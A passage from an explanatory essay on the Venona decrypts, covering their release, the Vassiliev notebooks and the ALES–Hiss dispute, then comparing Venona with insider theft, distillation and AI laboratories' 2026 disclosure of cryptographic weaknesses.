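In 1995 John Deutch, the director of Central Intelligence, began to release the translations with Senator Moynihan's support. The first set came out that July, and further releases followed. A public conference on Venona in October 1996 included the first of Gardner's special reports.

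| Release | Main contents | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| First | Atomic espionage | 49 |
| Second | KGB New York, 1942 and 1943 | more than 220 |
| Third | KGB New York and Washington, 1944 and 1945 | more than 500 |
| Fourth | KGB San Francisco and Mexico City; GRU and naval GRU in the United States | about 850 |
| Fifth | Europe, Latin America and Australia | well over 1,000 |
| Sixth | KGB messages left out by mistake, and fuller versions of earlier ones | 24 new |

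The usual total of about 3,000 includes every telegram that the codebreakers translated even partly, some with only a few readable phrases. NSA released only the last and best version of each. The released translation of a telegram that Gardner partly read in 1947 may therefore carry a date from the 1960s or 1970s, which makes it hard to establish what investigators knew at the time.

### What Vassiliev copied in Moscow

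Between 1994 and 1996 the Russian foreign intelligence service, which had inherited the KGB's files, let Alexander Vassiliev read some of them in return for payment. He copied and summarised documents by hand in notebooks. In 1999 he and the American historian Allen Weinstein published *The Haunted Wood*, based on this research. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, later put the notebooks online with an index that connects the notebooks' cover names to those in Venona.

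The last known telegram about Weisband, code-named ZVENO, dates from February 1945, before he had learned much at Arlington Hall. Vassiliev's notebooks add a 1948 KGB memorandum on what Weisband had delivered. Percy thinks its writer finished it around August of that year. American records suggest that the Soviet cipher changes had already begun by then.

Percy, drawing on Batvinis, also reports that Weisband lost contact with the KGB after Gouzenko and Bentley defected in the autumn of 1945 and regained it only in January 1948. If so, this would help explain the long delay before the losses of 1948, because Weisband could not report anything for most of that time. He would have had to wait more than a year to tell Moscow what he had seen at Gardner's desk in December 1946.

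The Russian service chose which files Vassiliev saw, but historians can compare his notes with Venona telegrams about the same people and events. The codebreakers had no access to the files he saw, so agreement between the two is good evidence that both are genuine.

### What do the messages prove?

In their book *Venona* (1999), John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, American historians of communism, accept most of the identifications. They compared the telegrams with FBI files and with American Communist Party records in Moscow, and found that these sources often supported what Bentley had said.

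Athan Theoharis, a historian of the FBI, agrees that the telegrams are conclusive evidence of Soviet espionage, but in *The Soviet Espionage Threat* he objects to what Haynes and Klehr infer from messages that nobody has read. Bentley accused Michael Greenberg, Joseph Gregg and Robert Miller, none of whom is named in any decrypted telegram. Haynes and Klehr suggest that unidentified cover names may refer to them. That is possible, but an unidentified cover name could refer to many people, so it does not corroborate Bentley's accusations.

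Theoharis also doubts how much harm some of the spies did. Silvermaster's group sent Moscow large amounts of data on American war production and troop numbers, but the United States was already giving its Soviet ally much of this information through Lend-Lease. This is a fair argument about the damage, but the group's members were still KGB agents.

Victor Navasky complained in *The Nation* in 2001 that Haynes and Klehr had published a long list of Americans with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, and that readers would assume everyone on it was a spy. A case from Vassiliev's files shows why caution is reasonable. In the 1930s the KGB believed it had three sources in the State Department, called Willie, Daniel and Albert, and paid them through a freelance journalist, Leo. It later found that Leo had only one source, Willie, and had kept the money for the other two. Before that discovery,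 a decrypted telegram about Daniel would have looked like proof of a second spy.

### ALES and Alger Hiss

The most disputed identification is that of Alger Hiss, a State Department official. Whittaker Chambers, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, accused him in 1948 of supplying secret documents in the 1930s. A jury convicted Hiss of perjury in January 1950, and he maintained his innocence until he died in 1996.

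On 30 March 1945 the KGB's Washington office reported on a talk with a GRU agent called ALES. He had worked for the GRU continuously since 1935 and led a small group, mostly his relatives. The group obtained only military information, and its members had recently received Soviet decorations. After the Yalta conference that February, when "he" had gone on to Moscow, a senior Soviet official had thanked ALES on the GRU's behalf. NSA's analysts later identified ALES as "probably" Hiss.

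The journey is the best clue, because Hiss attended the Yalta conference and was one of the few American officials who went on to Moscow with Secretary of State Stettinius. The 1935 date roughly matches Chambers's story, and the relatives could be Hiss's wife and his brother Donald, whom Chambers also accused of Communist ties.

John Lowenthal, a lawyer who had worked for Hiss, argued against identifying ALES as Hiss in a 2000 article. Chambers had described a man who supplied State Department papers, not the leader of a group that collected military information. The prosecution had also placed Hiss's spying in the 1930s, whereas ALES was still active in 1945. Lowenthal thought that the "he" who had gone to Moscow might be the Soviet official Andrei Vyshinsky rather than ALES. That reading is strained, since a KGB officer had little reason to report that a Soviet minister had gone home. The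 difference in the type of information is a better objection. In 2007 Kai Bird and Svetlana Chervonnaya proposed that ALES was Wilder Foote, another member of Stettinius's party. Foote's travel fits, but there is much less other evidence that he was a spy.

Theoharis attacks the supporting evidence. In August 1948 Chambers accused Hiss only of belonging to a Communist group, and he changed his story to espionage that December. Theoharis also found that the account of the case in *The Haunted Wood* rested on Weinstein's own earlier book rather than on KGB records. Vassiliev's notebooks contain a KGB list from December 1948 that names Hiss as a former agent, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks because Chambers's accusations had been in the newspapers for months by then.

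ALES was probably Hiss. Even if ALES was someone else, the State Department papers that Chambers produced, some of them notes in Hiss's handwriting, would still be evidence against Hiss. The GRU's files could settle the question of who ALES was, but they are closed, and even Vassiliev did not see them.

### What is still closed

NSA has withheld some names from the translations to protect people's privacy, though the sixth release included fuller versions of several dozen messages. West believes the British mainly removed names that would cause political embarrassment. NSA has also censored its own histories. In the public version of *American Cryptology*, it left the heading for Black Friday but blacked out the section below it.

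In 2026 Percy complained that even the published translations had become harder to use than they were twenty years earlier. NSA had replaced its old website with an alphabetical index of 100 pages, each listing 15 documents. These 1,500 entries were about half the advertised total, and the list stopped at titles beginning with "Moscow". The search function did not work, and readers could not select, for example, all the telegrams from New York. Percy asked NSA for an explanation in December 2025 and received no reply.

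Other collections fill only some of the gaps. The Wilson Center sorts its telegrams by city and service, but its Canberra file is incomplete. The Internet Archive has more than 3,200 items, but its text search is unreliable. Visitors can read Britain's undigitised files at the National Archives.

The codebreakers never read thousands of the telegrams, and nobody can resume work on them without the original groups of digits. Percy could not establish whether NSA or GCHQ still has those digits, or whether the cards or tapes that held them are still readable.

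### Could AI read the rest?

In December 2026 Flynn, writing in the magazine *National Review*, urged the US government to release the remaining intercepts and let independent researchers analyse them with AI. According to a Russian-language summary, Charter 97's *ИИ может раскрыть имена советских шпионов, скрытые в секретных архивах США* (2026), Flynn's main argument is that nearly half the Americans with cover names in the published telegrams remain unidentified. Percy had called for a similar effort in 2025.

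AI has been solving old ciphers quickly. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher in six hours a coded letter written on Napoleon's orders in 1809. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Schneier (2026) writes that AI is good at problems that need extensive searching and testing, although some of his readers doubt the solution he was discussing. Most old ciphers suit this approach because they reuse the same symbols, so a wrong guess in one line produces nonsense in another. A guess about a Venona telegram can be tested this way only where the telegram's additive also appears in another message.

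Some of the gaps meet that condition. The translations mark a passage "unrecovered" if the codebreakers could in theory have read it but did not have enough text. Often they had removed the additive and lacked only the meaning of a rare code group. An AI model could try every Russian word that fits the alphabetical order of the 1944 codebook and check each one against every telegram that contains the group. This would work poorly for a group that occurs only once or twice.

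AI could also search for duplicate pages that the codebreakers missed, and then separate the two messages. The difficulty of that second step depends on how well someone can predict the text. Suppose that a program can narrow each code group to $K$ equally likely choices in one message and $L$ in the other. That leaves $K \times L$ possible pairs at each position, of which about one in 10,000 will match the observed difference by chance. After $n$ groups, the expected number of wrong solutions is about

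$$\left(\frac{K \times L}{10{,}000}\right)^n.$$

With 50 choices on each side, the chance of even one wrong solution after ten groups is about one in a million, but with 200 there would be about a million wrong solutions. In a trade telegram's list of goods, $L$ could be very small. If the clerk's next group had only five likely values, the KGB's could have almost 2,000 and the expected number of wrong solutions would still fall with each group. If a language model predicted Russian telegrams better than Gardner's colleagues could, it would lower both numbers and might separate pairs that they couldn't.

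For this to work, NSA would have to release the dull trade telegrams and the codebooks that the analysts reconstructed, along with the spies' messages.

Researchers might identify more people without any new decryption. A September 1945 message praised an agent called TINA for information on the atomic bomb, but the codebreakers never learned who she was. The KGB files that Mitrokhin copied identified her as Melita Norwood, a British secretary. AI could compare the facts in the telegrams with personnel lists and travel records far faster than the FBI could in 1948, and could also check them against the Vassiliev notebooks. The people whose cover names appear least often would still be hard to identify.

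None of these methods can recover a passage enciphered with a page that Moscow used only once, because every text of the right length remains possible. Percy suggests that Moscow's questions to Canberra in 1947 and 1948 could help analysts guess phrases in the missing replies, but they could test a guess only on a duplicated page. On a page used once, an AI model could write two completely different, convincing replies from Canberra, and both would be consistent with the ciphertext.

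The slight unevenness that Hallock found in the pad digits would be almost useless by itself. West mentions that there were too many sixes. If sixes made up 12 percent of the digits instead of 10, a full page of 300 digits would reveal less than one bit of information about the message, too little to answer a single yes-or-no question.

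## 2024 to 2026: the comparison with secrets held by AI laboratories

AI laboratories also hold secrets that foreign governments want. Writers usually compare these secrets to the atomic bomb, not to Venona. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the best-known comparison in *Lock down the labs*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He points out that an AI model is only a large file of numbers on a server, so a rival can match years of work by stealing it. He asks readers to imagine that the Nazis had obtained an exact copy of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

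Fuchs and Hall gave Moscow information about the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the nuclear material and build the weapon. It tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. Someone who stole a finished AI model would skip most of the equivalent work, though they would need powerful computers to run it.

RAND, an American research institute, took a more technical approach in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. RAND examined how to protect them from a range of attackers and called for much greater investment immediately, in case AI advanced quickly.

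A RAND follow-up covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. A company can keep its model weights in a few well-guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they are much harder to contain. RAND describes five levels of security for them, matched to five levels of attacker. The leaking of insights is closer to the history of Venona than Aschenbrenner's example is, because Weisband learned much of what he knew by talking to colleagues and reading over their shoulders.

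### What the owner loses

The main difference between the two cases is that the owner of an AI model can go on using and selling it after a thief copies it, whereas the Americans could lose the ability to read new Soviet messages once Moscow knew they had it. Moscow could then replace the cipher, leaving the Americans with only the messages they had already collected.

| Secret | What a rival can do with it | What the owner still has |
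|---|---|---|
| That one of the rival's ciphers is readable | Replace the cipher | Old messages |
| The weights of an AI model | Run the same model | The model, with a smaller lead |
| Techniques for training models | Build better models | The techniques, with a smaller lead |
| How to break a cipher that everyone uses | Read other people's messages and stop using the cipher itself | The same ability, until users change the cipher |

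The theft of a model is also easier to miss. In 1948 the codebreakers knew that something had gone wrong, because Soviet systems went silent one after another. The owner of a stolen model might notice only that a rival's models had improved, which could have many causes.

A laboratory whose model is stolen can recover part of its lead by building a better one. AFSA could not restore its access to Soviet ciphers as easily, because it had to find new weaknesses in systems that Moscow controlled. But if the thief used the stolen model to speed up its own research, the laboratory might never regain the lead.

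### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and May 2023, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The documents described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

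The other case is still an allegation, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026, roughly two days after someone had installed it. Security cameras had filmed an engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look for the device, and that security staff found a similar one in a bag with his identity card.

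The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to do so. Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* says that OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and then dismissed him. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe he wanted to record sensitive discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

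Ding took technical documents, and a recorder in a conference room could have captured plans and research ideas. Neither case involved the theft of a model, but both fit RAND's concern about knowledge that is hard to secure.

The cases also differ in how much better access rules could have helped. Google had given Ding access to confidential files for his job. The OpenAI engineer, if the allegations are true, went somewhere he was not allowed to go. Weisband is the clearest example of someone with more access than he needed, since colleagues showed him work unrelated to his duties. Limiting people's access to what their work requires would help in a laboratory too, but it would also hinder research, because researchers solve problems by talking to other teams, just as Arlington Hall's codebreakers benefited from consulting a good Russian speaker.

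Detection was slow in two of the three cases. Weisband worked at Arlington Hall for more than five years before his suspension. Google did not discover Ding's earlier copying until around the end of 2023, about a year and a half after it began. OpenAI's staff found the recorder within days. Three cases are too few to show that companies are getting better at detection, and they leave out spies who were never caught.

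The Ding case also shows that secrecy does not always prevent a trial. AFSA avoided publicity about Weisband partly because a prosecution might have revealed the codebreaking. In Ding's case, prosecutors could describe Google's trade secrets in general terms without destroying their value, and they had records of what he had copied.

Companies, however, have their own reasons to keep quiet about a breach. In early 2023 a hacker gained access to an internal OpenAI discussion forum. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public or the FBI, *The New York Times* reported in July 2024. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. That may have been right, but other laboratories lost a chance to learn from the incident.

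### Distillation: copying without an insider

A rival can also learn from a stronger model without recruiting anyone who works on it, through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. In September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models.

The law is less clear here than in Ding's case. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, because those developers have also made their own advances.

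Distillation resembles Gardner's work more than Weisband's. Gardner used Soviet telegrams sent through commercial cable companies to reconstruct a codebook he had never seen. A developer who distils a model likewise sees only its answers and uses them to reproduce some of its abilities. Stolen weights would give the developer an exact copy of the model.

Background checks and locked rooms cannot prevent this, because the laboratory sells access to the model's answers. It can keep a model for internal use only, but then it gives up the revenue, and its employees become the main way the model's secrets could leak.

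### The weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest parallel to Venona is a set of discoveries about codebreaking that two American laboratories have kept partly secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had made its discoveries separately and promptly reported them to the US government. Both restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

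The statement described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics of existing ciphers and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. They are also separate from the research on post-quantum ciphers that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

The New York Times has since reported that the AI models found a flaw in a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. Web browsers, messaging services and banking apps use elliptic curves to protect data. Anthropic reportedly knew of the flaw by October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that private talks between the laboratories and the government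 had begun in the summer. He adds that the laboratories had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Arlington Hall had to hide its success completely because it wanted Moscow to keep using the faulty pads. The laboratories and NSA want users to change their ciphers, so they have announced the danger and withheld only the details. On 2 December NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026) reports that eight technology companies supported the call.

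A spy today would therefore do a different kind of damage. Weisband's information helped Moscow close a gap in its own security. The intelligence officials in VandeHei's account fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. Such a theft would become less harmful as more people changed their ciphers, whereas the secret of Venona lost its value for current intelligence once Moscow changed its cipher systems.

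NSA's interests are more complicated because it protects American communications and also reads foreign ones. It could exploit a weakness that other governments have not yet fixed, but it is not publicly known whether it has done so with these discoveries.

Venona's more direct lesson is that a new cipher cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. New pads could not protect the telegrams already in Arlington Hall's files. The notice quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, but this will mainly protect what they send afterwards.

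The exposure could also be broader than in Venona, where codebreakers could read only telegrams enciphered with duplicated pages. A mathematical weakness could affect every message that relied on the vulnerable cipher. But if each attack needed a lot of computing power, an adversary might attack only the most valuable messages.

### Can a few laboratories keep the discovery?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports careful disclosure, which gives defenders time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway and because people trust ciphers that have survived attempts to break them. The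 article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Her argument is stronger for mathematics than it would have been for Venona. Anyone with a capable AI model can study elliptic curves, but the duplicate pages came from one Soviet printing error, and only someone with a large collection of the right telegrams could exploit them.

The discoveries seem to support her, since two companies found weaknesses within a fairly short time. The strength of that support depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand. If its researchers began without any hint, others could probably do the same. But the word "replicated" in Tangermann's account might mean that the researchers knew roughly what to look for, which would make the task easier. In their joint statement, the companies say only that they worked separately.

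Even if rediscovery is likely, a delay of several months could give banks and software companies more time to replace their ciphers. A pause in research also limits how much a spy can steal, an advantage missing from Goldwasser's argument. But it may also mean that defenders learn of other weaknesses later than their adversaries do.

The government has apparently chosen to slow the work. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at NSA's request, in a report The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The joint statement mentions no pause and cites Goldwasser's argument against slowing legitimate research. VandeHei is unsure whether every laboratory complied. NSA told The New York Times that it was working with the laboratories on defence, not "slowing down advances in technology".

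The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, and whether to demand to see important findings first. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

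Weisband had a clearance, so the history of Venona gives little reason to rely on clearances alone. A clearance requirement would also exclude many foreign and academic cryptographers. Goldwasser considers their open attempts to break ciphers one of the main reasons to trust the ciphers that survive. The American rules of January 1949, which kept codebreaking tasks separate, came closer to addressing the weakness Weisband had exploited. AI laboratories could limit access to the details of an attack in a similar way while still telling others that they need to change their ciphers.
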